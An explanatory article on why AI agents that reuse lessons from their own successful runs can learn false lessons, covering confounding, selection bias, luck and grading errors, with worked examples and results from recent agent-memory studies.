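# Learning from Logged Outcomes: Why AI Agents That Copy Their Own Successes Can Learn False Lessons

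## What an agent's log records and what copying success means

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal over many steps. It reads the situation, picks an action such as a web search, a database query or an edit to a file, reads the result, and then picks the next action. Many agents keep a log of past tasks that records the situation, the text the agent received, what it did, and how the result scored. Developers increasingly feed that log back into later work. A lesson is anything an agent keeps from past work to guide later work, such as a complete example run, a written rule, a skill or an entry in a playbook.

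Agents commonly choose lessons by keeping what appeared in successful runs. But a run can succeed for reasons unrelated to the lessons in it. A lesson that improves nothing may therefore appear mostly in successful runs, and the agent will keep applying it. Such a false lesson is hard to spot from the log, which records how runs went with the lesson but not how the same runs would have gone without it.

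### One task, from goal to stored record

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, built a simple agent and tested it in environments including ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through typed commands. Suppose the goal is to heat a potato and put it on the counter. The agent first searches its store of past runs for those most similar to this goal. It does this by turning each text into a vector of numbers and comparing the angles between vectors. The language model reads the closest matches and writes a plan. The environment then returns an observation of the room, and the model writes a line of reasoning. The agent uses that reasoning to search the store again, and the model issues a command. This loop repeats until the task ends or the agent has used up its 30 steps. The score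 is 1 if every condition of the goal holds and 0 otherwise.

What remains afterwards is a record that researchers call a trajectory:

$$\tau = (g, p, \{(o_t, r_t, a_t)\}_{t=1}^{T}, s)$$

Here $g$ is the goal, $p$ the plan, $o_t$, $r_t$ and $a_t$ the observation, reasoning and action at step $t$, and $s$ the final score. The trajectory does not include the examples that the agent read along the way, so they cannot be identified from the trajectory alone. Sarukkai and colleagues separately recorded which stored runs the agent retrieved on each task, and how often, because one of their methods needed this information.

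Recording "the lessons shown" takes some care, because a lesson can drop out at several points between the store and the model. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) uses separate indicators for whether a memory is in the store, whether the search returns it, and whether the final prompt contains it. Each condition requires the one before it. A length limit may still cut off the end of a memory that reaches the prompt. Exposure to a lesson means that the agent's input contained it on a given task, and exposure to an action means that the agent tried it.

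Agents often don't use the memories they are given. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, recorded the requests that reached the model in 8,000 runs, covering all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Across three memory systems, most of the delivered entries were irrelevant to the task, and the agents left between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones unused. Success rates stayed within 0.4 percentage points of those of agents with no memory. How an agent used a memory also did not always match the outcome. Of the runs in which the agent made beneficial use of a memory, 23.2% still failed, and 5 of the 16 runs with harmful use succeeded. Sixteen runs is a very small group, and a language-model judge with access to each task's reference solution made the ratings. The ratings describe what happened within a run, not how the run would have gone without the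 memory.

There are two reasons to log exposure as well as use. The names and descriptions of skills in a prompt can change an agent's behaviour even when it never opens one of them, according to *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a critical review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills. Exposure is also what a developer controls directly.

### Where agents keep lessons

The ALFWorld agent keeps whole runs in an example bank and pastes excerpts into later prompts. Other systems store what they learn in compressed form. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, classifies stores of experience by how abstract their contents are, from raw trajectories to distilled strategies. A written rule might be to check the database's table names before writing a query. A skill packages a procedure, sometimes as executable code, that the agent can load when a task seems to need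 it. *SkillOS* (2026) describes skills as a newer form of memory alongside reusable workflows and distilled insights, and says they have spread because they are modular and easy to customise.

Lessons can also be stored in the model's weights. STaR and ReST-EM, two training methods that *ENGRAM* (2026) discusses, have a model generate solutions, filter them, and train on those that pass. The selection is similar to that of an example bank, but a lesson in the weights is much harder to remove. A developer can leave a written rule out of any given prompt, whereas measuring the effect of a lesson in the weights means comparing two versions of the model, because the lesson is present on every task. *ENGRAM* also moves stored experience into weights. Before it allows the external record to be deleted, it compares the updated model without retrieval of past episodes against the original model with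 retrieval.

### The success-copying rule

Success copying means reusing or reinforcing behaviour because it appears in successful runs, without comparing those runs to what would have happened otherwise. In the simplest version, the agent adds a trajectory to the store if $s = 1$ and discards it if $s = 0$. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes self-evolving agents in general as reusing successful solution patterns on similar tasks and avoiding past errors.

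The rule is attractive because it needs no human labels beyond a score, which the environment often supplies. Lessons in text also carry over from one model to another, and a handful of them can help where training would need far more data. A successful run is a complete worked answer, so the model can imitate all of it, whereas using a failed run requires someone to work out which steps were bad. Sarukkai and colleagues gave this as their reason for dropping failures.

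Their experiment is good evidence that the rule can work. They compared an agent that kept a fixed set of human-made examples with one that started from the same set and added each of its own successes. Both agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the results are averages over five random seeds. Besides ALFWorld, they tested the agents on InterCode-SQL, where the agent queries an unfamiliar database to answer a question, and Wordcraft, a puzzle about combining elements into new ones.

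| | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 3,500 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Separate test tasks | 134 | 234 | 500 |
| Human-made starting examples | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| Success with the fixed examples | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Success after accumulating own successes | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Success after also curating the store | 93% | 82% | 69% |
| Success after fine-tuning on the curated runs | 96% | 79% | 74% |

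Plain accumulation did about as well as letting the fixed-example agent try each task two or three times and keeping the best attempt. On ALFWorld it reached 89%, while the fixed examples reached 88% with GPT-4o, a larger model. Most of the gain came in the first quarter of the training tasks. The last row of the table gives the results of using the same data for training, which did better than the example bank on two benchmarks and worse on InterCode-SQL.

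Because the test tasks never entered the store, the gap between the fixed and the growing store is a fair estimate of the grown store's overall effect on this agent. It doesn't show that each run in the store helps. None of the configurations in the main comparison added failed runs, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of selecting successes from the benefit of having more, and more closely matched, examples. Five repetitions of the same collection procedure also produced databases of visibly different quality, and certain additions made the agent worse. Sarukkai and colleagues trace part of this to runs that succeeded despite bad decisions, because later runs repeated those decisions. Copying also changes what the agent tries next, so an early accident can spread to later runs. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) concludes that agents need to evaluate their skills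 and remove obsolete ones, as well as store successes.

Large firms are now working on versions of this idea. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) announced "procedural memory" for its Foundry Agent Service in June. The service reviews past trajectories for successful patterns, inefficient routes and missing steps, then writes procedures that state when they apply and what to do. When a similar task comes up, it gives the agent the relevant ones. Microsoft's own evaluations found an improvement of about 5% on two benchmarks, and its documentation lists the feature as enabled by default. In September 2026, Business Standard described this work and Google's Dream-RSI, which tests new search strategies against records of old ones, as part of a wider shift towards treating agents' work history as a resource.

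### Success when shown, and the effect of showing

To pick out the better examples, Sarukkai and colleagues gave each stored run a score:

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{R}(\tau)} o_i \, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{R}(\tau)} f_i(\tau)}$$

$\mathcal{R}(\tau)$ is the set of tasks on which the agent retrieved run $\tau$ as an example, $o_i$ is 1 if task $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times the agent retrieved $\tau$ during that task. Apart from the weighting by $f_i(\tau)$, $Q$ is the success rate on tasks where the agent read the example, or $E[Y \mid \text{shown}]$ in standard notation, where $Y$ is the outcome. $Q$ doesn't measure how much the example helped, but it carries some information. Stores built from the highest-scoring run for each training task beat stores built from the lowest-scoring ones on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, and on InterCode-SQL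 while the stores were small.

A lesson's benefit on a task depends on two outcomes, $Y(1)$ if the agent sees the lesson and $Y(0)$ if it does not. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to non-experimental data. The causal effect of a lesson is the average difference, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, over a stated set of tasks.

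Take four tasks with invented outcomes, where the agent reads the lesson every time.

| Task | With the lesson, Y(1) | Without it, Y(0) | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | success |
| B | success | success | success |
| C | success | failure | success |
| D | failure | success | failure |

The logged success rate is 75%. It would also have been 75% without the lesson, because the lesson made task C succeed and task D fail, so its average effect is zero. A developer with only the log cannot see the column for $Y(0)$, and other values in that column would fit the log equally well. The lesson's effect could then range from a loss of 25 percentage points, if all four tasks would have succeeded without it, to a gain of 75, if all four would have failed.

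More logging of the same kind cannot fill that column. Let $D$ be 1 when the agent sees the lesson and 0 when it does not. The recorded outcome is then

$$Y = D \cdot Y(1) + (1 - D) \cdot Y(0)$$

and one of the two terms always vanishes. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) writes the same equation for any number of actions, with choices among advertisements as the example. Running the task a second time without the lesson helps less than one might expect, since, as Zhang points out, an agent's runs vary even on a fixed task: the model samples its words at random, and servers and environments add variation of their own. A second run yields a fresh draw of $Y(0)$, which may differ from what the first run would have produced. Many runs with and without the lesson can recover the average effect, though never the missing entry for one particular run.

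Comparing tasks where the lesson appeared with tasks where it did not is also not enough, because something such as task difficulty may affect both whether the agent sees the lesson and how the task turns out. This is called confounding, and it is why the way lessons reach the agent matters. The propensity of a lesson is the probability that the agent sees it in a given situation. A search that always returns the six closest matches gives every lesson a propensity of 0 or 1 on each task. If the system instead fills one place in the prompt by picking at random, with equal chances, from 20 candidates, each has a propensity of 1/20 for that place, and similar tasks will occur both with and without it. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), which covers learning from partial logs like these, traces propensity scoring to work by Rosenbaum and Rubin in 1983.

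### The minimum log

Exposure-aware learning means recording how each lesson came to be used and correcting for that before crediting the lesson with an outcome. The term has no settled technical definition for agents. It has a different meaning in imaging research, where *Joint Video Multi-Frame Interpolation and Deblurring under Unknown Exposure Time* (2023) uses "exposure-aware" to describe software that adapts to a camera's exposure time.

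The practice of logging decisions and their outcomes is older than language-model agents. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) described a Microsoft service that made choices such as which news story to put at the top of a page. The service logged the context, the action, the reward and the probability of that action for every decision. A reader's click gave information only about the story shown, so a site that never showed sports stories to some group of readers could not learn whether that group preferred them. The equivalent log for an agent with a store of lessons needs five fields in addition to the trajectory and its score.

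- Eligible lessons: everything that could have reached the agent on this task, including what did not. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, explain the need for it. If the search never returns a memory, adding it to the store or deleting it changes nothing, so its measured benefit is zero, the same as for a useless memory. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, this failure affected 54% of the memories that the questions required. On LoCoMo, a similar benchmark, the figure was 67%.
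- Lessons shown: the exact text in the prompt, after any shortening, and the step at which it arrived.
- Propensity: the probability at the moment of choice. Agarwal and colleagues warn that logging systems often record the end of the pipeline in place of the choice itself. Editors at MSN, Microsoft's news site, sometimes locked a story in position, and a typical system would log only their override. An agent's log has the same problem if the system draws a lesson at random and a length limit then removes it from the prompt. The log should show both events.
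- Agent version: the model, the prompt, the search method and the state of the store. The store in the ALFWorld experiment grew with every success, so the agent that met task 3,000 was no longer the agent that met task 10, and a lesson's propensity had changed with it.
- Score source: who or what decided that the run succeeded. Microsoft (2026) scores its STATE-Bench tests in two ways. Where a task changes data, a program compares the final state with the correct one. For procedural and informational tasks, a language model judges whether the agent followed the expected process. The two kinds of success can be wrong in different ways.

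Existing systems already record some of this. *MemGuard* (2026), a system for managing agent memories, stores a verifier's label, a confidence value, a source status and a usage count with each memory. Its published record format has no field for propensity or for the tasks where a memory was eligible but left out of the prompt. Combining usage counts with outcomes gives $E[Y \mid \text{shown}]$, the average outcome when a memory is shown, but no estimate of $Y(0)$, the outcome without it.

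## Why success after using a lesson does not show that the lesson helped

If a developer compares tasks where the agent saw a lesson with tasks where it did not, the comparison is likely to be confounded. A search returns a lesson because some feature of the task matches it, and that feature may also make the task easy or hard. This confounding is present the first time the developer reads the log, before the agent has copied anything.

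### A useless lesson that seems to add 36 points

Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, whether or not it reads the lesson first. The search returns the lesson on 80 of the easy tasks but only 20 of the hard ones.

| | Agent saw the lesson | Agent did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) |
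| Hard tasks | 6 of 20 succeed (30%) | 24 of 80 succeed (30%) |
| All tasks | 78 of 100 succeed (78%) | 42 of 100 succeed (42%) |

In the bottom row, a lesson that does nothing appears to raise the success rate by 36 percentage points. If the agent instead sees the lesson on 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones, the columns swap and the same lesson appears to lower the success rate by 36 points. Under this second pattern, even a lesson that truly added 10 points on every task would appear to lower the success rate by 26 points.

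With $D = 1$ for tasks where the agent saw the lesson, the difference in the log splits into two parts:

$$E[Y \mid D=1] - E[Y \mid D=0] = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid D=1] + \big( E[Y(0) \mid D=1] - E[Y(0) \mid D=0] \big)$$

The first term on the right is the lesson's effect on the tasks where the agent saw it. The bracket is how much better those tasks would have gone than the others if the agent had never seen the lesson. In the example, the effect is zero and the bracket is $(0.8 - 0.2) \times (0.9 - 0.3) = 0.36$. With 200,000 tasks in the same proportions, the difference would still be 36 points, and it would be highly statistically significant even though the lesson has no effect.

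Estimating the bracket takes extra runs without the lesson, which Cho and Park (2026) carried out in *Skill Following*. They let 17 language models search a small library of written skills while solving coding and mathematics problems, then ran every problem again without the search tool. They calculated two figures for each model. The first was the usual comparison between problems where the model retrieved a skill and problems where it did not. The second compared runs with and without the tool on only the problems where the model had retrieved a skill.

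On coding, 13 of the models gave usable results on each of four sets of problems. In 17 of these 52 cases, comparing problems where the model retrieved a skill with problems where it did not gave the opposite sign from comparing its results with and without the tool on the problems where it retrieved one. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B did 14 points better where it retrieved a skill, but on those same problems it did 39 points worse than it had without the tool. On one coding set, Qwen3-235B appeared to lose 7 points when it retrieved a skill, but it did 15.5 points better on those problems than it had without the tool. The runs without the tool also showed that the two groups of problems differed in difficulty to begin with.

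Some of the 52 comparisons are also weak because they include very few problems on which the model did not retrieve skills. On one set, DeepSeek-V3.2 retrieved skills on 78 of 80 problems, so its apparent gain of 46 points comes from comparing those 78 problems with the other two.

### Successes that would have happened anyway

Success copying credits a lesson with every success that followed, including those on tasks the agent could already do.

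In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent that succeeds with a skill also succeeds without it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, here meaning only that the rule for using skills improves with experience.) They chose 12 tasks for each of 20 written skills for logic problems and medical calculations. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, attempted every task once with the skill in its prompt and once without. Both runs succeeded in 204 of the 240 pairs. Only the run with the skill succeeded in 23, only the run without it succeeded in 7, and both failed in 6.

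A log of the runs with skills would show 227 successes out of 240, or 94.6%. The runs without skills succeeded 211 times, or 87.9%, so the skills added less than 7 points. The model also solved the task without the skills in 204 of the 227 successful cases, about nine in ten.

Guo and colleagues then built SkillApt, a system that uses these pairs to decide whether to load a skill on a new task. It finds up to five past tasks for that skill whose wording is most similar to the new task's. Each pair scores 1 if only the run with the skill succeeded, 0 if only the run without it did, and ½ if both had the same result. SkillApt averages the scores, giving more weight to closer matches and pulling the average towards ½ when there is little evidence. It loads the skill only if the result exceeds ½.

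A comparison version learned only from the runs with skills. It used the same tasks and averaging, but a past task scored 1 whenever the run with the skill had succeeded. Both versions were tested on 160 new tasks.

| Rule for loading the skill | Task success | Share of tasks where it loads the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Never load | 81.9% | 0% |
| SkillApt, learning from paired runs | 91.3% | 26.3% |
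| Version learning from with-skill runs only | 91.3% | 99.4% |

The with-only version learned to load skills for almost every task, because almost every task had succeeded with a skill present. These skills suited their tasks well, so the unnecessary loading added text but did not lower the success rate. Loading the skill on every task used an average of 1,823 tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, compared with 1,189 for SkillApt.

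That was not true of a second group of 12 skills. On its medical calculations, the model solved 63 of 80 tasks with the skill and 73 of 80 without it. A log of only the runs with the skill would show a 79% success rate, even though the skills lowered that rate by about 12 points. SkillApt loaded none of these skills, but it had very few past pairs for them and leaves a skill out by default.

Each condition had only one run per task, so chance accounts for some of the 23 apparent rescues and 7 apparent harms. In a separate test of skills that looked relevant but were not the right ones, the model failed 12 tasks that it had completed without the skill. When Guo and colleagues reran those 12 tasks, only six failed again. They treat each pair of runs as a noisy observation and do not claim to have identified causal effects.

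### Lessons that arrive with trouble

A lesson can also look harmful because it is used in difficult work. Bob, an autonomous coding agent, publishes analyses of its own sessions on a blog. Its system adds lessons to the prompt when keywords match, then scores how productive the session was. One post, *When Helpful Lessons Look Harmful*, compared average scores with and without each lesson over 577 sessions. Sixteen lessons appeared harmful, some with p-values below 0.001. Sessions with a lesson on verifying external actions scored 0.128 lower on average than sessions without it, a large gap given that the average session scored only 0.140.

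The post attributes nearly all of this to the type of session. The lessons' keywords matched lists of open code reviews, failed automated tests and notifications. Sessions spent responding to those produce less new work than sessions spent building features, and the score rewards new work. The lesson on external actions appeared in 58% of sessions, which suggests its keywords matched the general background more than any particular need for the advice.

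Bob (2026), in *Why Your Recovery Lessons Look Harmful*, describes a different cause of the same result, using 308 sessions. A lesson on resolving merge conflicts, which arise when two sets of code changes clash, had keywords taken from the error messages. Sessions where it appeared scored 0.203 lower, but they were already in trouble when the agent saw the advice, and that trouble had triggered the lesson. Bob warns that an automatic selector would learn to suppress such lessons in the sessions where the agent needs them.

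This is an uncontrolled account of one system, and its explanations are plausible but untested. The first post recommends analyzing each type of session separately but says that the agent has not built such an analysis. Some of the 16 lessons may really be harmful. The evidence for the lessons that the posts call helpful has the same weakness. One lesson, on formatting commit messages (the notes that accompany finished code changes), had a positive difference of 0.237. Its keywords include "commit message", and a session that has reached the point of writing one may already have been going well.

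### Offering, retrieving and following a skill

Comparing runs by whether the agent was exposed to a lesson also measures a different effect from comparing them by whether it used the lesson. Zhang argues that the effects of offering, retrieving and following a skill are separate causal questions, each needing its own comparison.

The effect of offering a skill compares runs where the library is available with runs where it is not, over all tasks. If $\mu_1(x)$ is the chance of success on task $x$ with the library and $\mu_0(x)$ the chance without it, the effect is

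$$\tau = E_x[\mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x)]$$

The effect of making skills available includes changes on tasks where the agent never opens one, and these changes can be large. On the mathematics problems in Cho and Park's study, giving Qwen2.5-7B the search tool lowered its success by 65.8 points. The model never obtained a skill, so no skill's text could have caused that loss.

Measuring the effect of retrieving and loading a skill requires a narrower comparison, between loading and not loading the skill at a point where the agent would have loaded it. The skill descriptions in the prompt, the remaining budget and the rules for the rest of the run must be the same in both cases. Zhang describes a hypothetical library whose short skill descriptions help on every task but whose full skills are worthless. Offering this library raises the success rate, including in runs where the agent opens a skill,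 even though opening the skill has no effect.

An agent follows a skill when its later actions depend on what it read. Researchers usually check this after the run by having a person or another model read and label the record.

Selection can still bias the result if we compare each run where the agent retrieved or followed the skill with a run of the same task without it. Using the same task removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but runs of the same task also vary, and whether the agent retrieves or follows the skill may be related to how well the run is going.

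Zhang shows this with coin tosses. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on 100 identical tasks, and its skill library has no effect. Suppose also that the agent happens to retrieve a skill in exactly the runs that will succeed. It then retrieves a skill on about 50 tasks and succeeds on all of them. In separate runs of those 50 tasks without the library, it succeeds about 25 times. The library therefore appears to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points, even though the comparison uses the same tasks.

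Let $R = 1$ mark the runs where the agent retrieved a skill, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be the outcomes with and without the library. If the two runs are independent, then

$$E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid R=1] = E[\mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x) \mid R=1] + E[Y_1 - \mu_1(x) \mid R=1]$$

The last term is how much better the agent did on the selected runs than it usually does on those tasks. In the coin example, it accounts for the whole 50 points. It can also be negative, for instance if an agent searches for help after making a mistake. A useful skill will then look harmful.

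This weakens Cho and Park's same-problem figures as measures of what retrieval does. They started both runs in each pair from the same random seed. If the seed made both runs lucky or unlucky, some of the selection bias would cancel, but nobody knows how much, because the two prompts differed. Cho and Park describe these figures as specific to their procedure and not as unbiased causal effects.

Cho and Park's data also show that keeping only the runs that followed a skill would be misleading. They had GPT-5.5 label how DeepSeek-V3.2 handled the skills it retrieved. Compared with runs without the tool, success was 2 points lower where the answer used the skill appropriately, 21 points lower where it showed no clear use, and 53 points lower where it misapplied the skill or broke the output format. A broken output format is itself a reason for failing, so the label partly picks out failed runs.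 The differences therefore do not show that following the skills properly prevents most of the damage. When Cho and Park replaced the skills with irrelevant ones, the overall loss changed only from 15.9 points to 15.1. For this model, most of the loss seems to come from something other than the content of the skills.

### Credit in the lessons that agents write

An agent that writes its own lessons also has to judge which parts of a run were worth repeating. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked these judgments by having three paid annotators compare lessons with the runs behind them. The lessons came from three systems that keep the model's weights fixed and store what they learn as memories, skills or operating instructions. The agents learned only from failed runs and did not receive the official scores.

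Zhao and colleagues found what they call false success attribution in 19.7% to 43.8% of the updates they reviewed, depending on the model, the system and the benchmark. In these updates, the lesson presented something that had contributed to the failure as good practice. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate, on a simulated online shop, and Qwen3.5-27B had the highest, when writing skills for the ALFWorld household.

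In one ALFWorld run, the goal was to look at a statue under a desk lamp. The agent spent its first 20 steps searching ten drawers, then found the statue on the first shelf it visited. It left the statue there, kept looking for the lamp and ran out of steps. In its lesson for future agents, it recommended the "ordered approach" of searching every container of one type before moving to the next, even though that search had used up the steps it needed to finish.

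Every run in this experiment had failed, so the percentages do not measure how often agents draw false lessons from successes. The same mechanism could also affect lessons from successes, since a good result gives less reason to look for bad decisions like those Sarukkai and colleagues found in some successful runs. Other errors were at least as common, with between 24.6% and 53.2% of updates giving the wrong cause for the failure.

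A lesson can also be accurate and still have no effect. Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons they had verified by hand. On new tasks, four of the five set-ups they tested finished no better than the same agent without lessons. Inspection suggested the advice was tied too closely to the tasks it came from. However, learning from successful runs produced larger gains on new tasks than learning from failures, so success is a useful filter for a store of lessons as a whole.

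### When adjusting for difficulty works

One solution is to compare tasks of the same difficulty. In the table above, the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard tasks, with or without the lesson, so looking at each group separately correctly shows that the lesson has no effect. Bob's proposal to analyse each type of session separately follows the same reasoning and may well remove most of the false alarms.

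Comparing success rates within groups of tasks works if, in each group, the tasks where the agent saw the lesson would have gone as well on average without it as the other tasks did. This is hard to achieve because logs rarely record difficulty directly, so developers have to rely on stand-ins such as task type or length. Suppose the 200 tasks carry a difficulty label that is right 80% of the time, regardless of whether the agent saw the lesson. Among tasks labelled easy, the success rate is then 86.5% with the lesson and 60% without it. Among those labelled hard, it is 60% with the lesson and 33.5% without it. The useless lesson still appears to add 26.5 percentage points in both groups, so grouping by this label removes only about a quarter of the error.

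Adjustment also requires examples of each kind of task both with and without the lesson. Bob's suggestion to account for merge conflicts fails this requirement if the keywords catch every conflict, because the agent then sees the lesson in every session with one. A statistical model will still produce an estimate, by extrapolating from sessions without conflicts. Randomly assigning which sessions include the lesson avoids this problem.

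A developer can safely group tasks by what was known before the agent saw the lesson, such as the request or the size of the codebase. Grouping by the number of errors or steps in the run is riskier because the lesson can change both, even if they seem to measure difficulty better. If a lesson helps only by preventing merge conflicts, comparing just the sessions without conflicts would hide its benefit, because the developer would be comparing sessions where the lesson prevented a conflict with sessions that were never going to have one.

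## How luck and wrong grades enter stored lessons

Even without confounding, an agent can learn a false lesson from a lucky success or a wrong grade. An agent may guess the right answer and earn a correct score, or a grader may accept a faulty answer. Repeating the task usually exposes a lucky success, but it is much less likely to expose a wrong grade, because a grader that accepts a faulty answer once will probably accept it again.

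### Picking winners from noise

Suppose an agent tries ten tactics five times each. None of the tactics has any effect, and every attempt succeeds half the time. A particular tactic succeeds on all five attempts with probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, so the chance that at least one of the ten does so is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{10} \approx 0.27$$

Suppose an agent tries ten useless tactics five times each, and every attempt has a 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one tactic succeeds four or more times is 87%. An agent that keeps its best performer will therefore usually keep a useless tactic with a success rate of 80% or better, and that tactic will succeed only half the time in future. A tactic that works 70% of the time has only a 17% chance of a perfect record over five attempts.

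More attempts solve this problem, but they don't fix a confounded comparison. With 50 attempts per tactic, the chance that any of the ten useless tactics reaches an 80% success rate falls to about 1 in 8,000. But the simplest success copying stores a run after a single success, and half of all useless tactics would pass that test.

### Do written lessons carry luck forward?

Many agents write an explanation of what happened, which could either filter out luck or turn it into a rule. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested which happens. It used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or rebuilding a search index. Each task offered two tools that cost the same and differed only in reliability. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

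Nakayashiki scripted a previous run with one of the tools and assigned its outcome. Each run had two versions, identical except that one ended in success and the other in a temporary error. The gap between the tools was wide enough that one more result could not change which was better.

A language model then wrote a lesson from the run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a memory system that has one instruction for writing lessons from successes and another for failures. A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the result of the previous run and one stored note, and chose a tool for the next run. The note was the lesson, the lesson from the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare instruction to use the worse tool. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers, and Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before the main experiment.

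After a chance failure of the better tool, the models switched to the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they had the lesson from that failure. With the irrelevant fact they did so 0.4% of the time, and with the lesson from a success also 0.4%. The main measure removes whatever effect the news of a failure has by itself:

$$(Y_{\text{failure, lesson}} - Y_{\text{success, lesson}}) - (Y_{\text{failure, irrelevant}} - Y_{\text{success, irrelevant}})$$

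Here $Y$ is the share of answers that chose the worse tool. The result was 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6. The lesson gave the model no observations beyond those already in the log.

Some of these choices were defensible. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the logs that included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. It was 18.1 points in the other half, where it could be reasonable to suspect that the tool was still broken.

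Good luck had almost no effect. After a lucky success of the worse tool, the models chose that tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. The effect was 0.2 points (interval −0.1 to 0.5). Lucky successes are the most important case for success copying, but this test was easy because the models could see a log showing that the lucky tool was worse. An agent without such a log has little evidence to weigh against a lucky success, and Nakayashiki did not test that case.

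The models differed widely in how they responded to bad luck. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The last two columns give results for two revised versions of the lesson-writing instructions.

| Model | Standard lesson | Irrelevant fact | Lesson after judging the decision | Lesson from a single neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
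| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
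| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The top six models met the study's criterion for carrying luck forward. These model-by-model results are exploratory. Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so the results don't show whether the problem came from how the models wrote the lessons or how they read them.

One revision told the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand. The other replaced the separate success and failure instructions with a single instruction that let the writer say that nothing needed to change. Both lowered the average, though neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Every failure in the study was random, so it is unknown whether the same wording would stop an agent from noticing a tool that had really broken.

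In one published example, Qwen 3.8 Max reasonably advised that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other in the same run, but the next session applied this advice to its first choice in a new run. In another, after a similar failure, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that about one run in eight was bound to fail and that the choice had been sound. Nakayashiki did not measure how common either kind of lesson was. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never obeyed the bare instruction to use the worse tool, but their own lessons influenced their choices, so a model that resists bad instructions may still follow bad lessons.

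The experiment covers one lesson, read once, on invented tasks, and does not measure how often real agents face such choices. Language models did most of the design, analysis and drafting, and no outside human reviewer has assessed the study.

### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested two systems over a long series of tasks: ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which writes reusable step-by-step procedures from successful runs. Both operated a web browser with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The benchmarks were WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that require understanding images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). Ye and colleagues ran each method three times, starting with an empty memory each time, whereas earlier studies had usually reported a single pass through the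 tasks.

On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across twelve groups of tasks and two methods, memory increased the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, and both methods share the same baseline, so the 24 comparisons are not independent. Still, one would expect more variation if chance events early in a run enter the memory and affect later tasks.

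This variation makes small improvements hard to trust. For example, ReasoningBank raised average success on WebArena by 1.5 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

Ye and colleagues also found that the usual task order starts with easy tasks. On parts of WebArena, the agent without memory succeeded about 75% of the time at first, but less than 40% of the time after about 150 tasks. They shuffled the tasks into two random orders and ran both methods three times in each order.

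| Average success | No memory | Usual order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

When the order changed, both methods did worse on WebArena than using no memory, but ReasoningBank did not show this harm on VisualWebArena.

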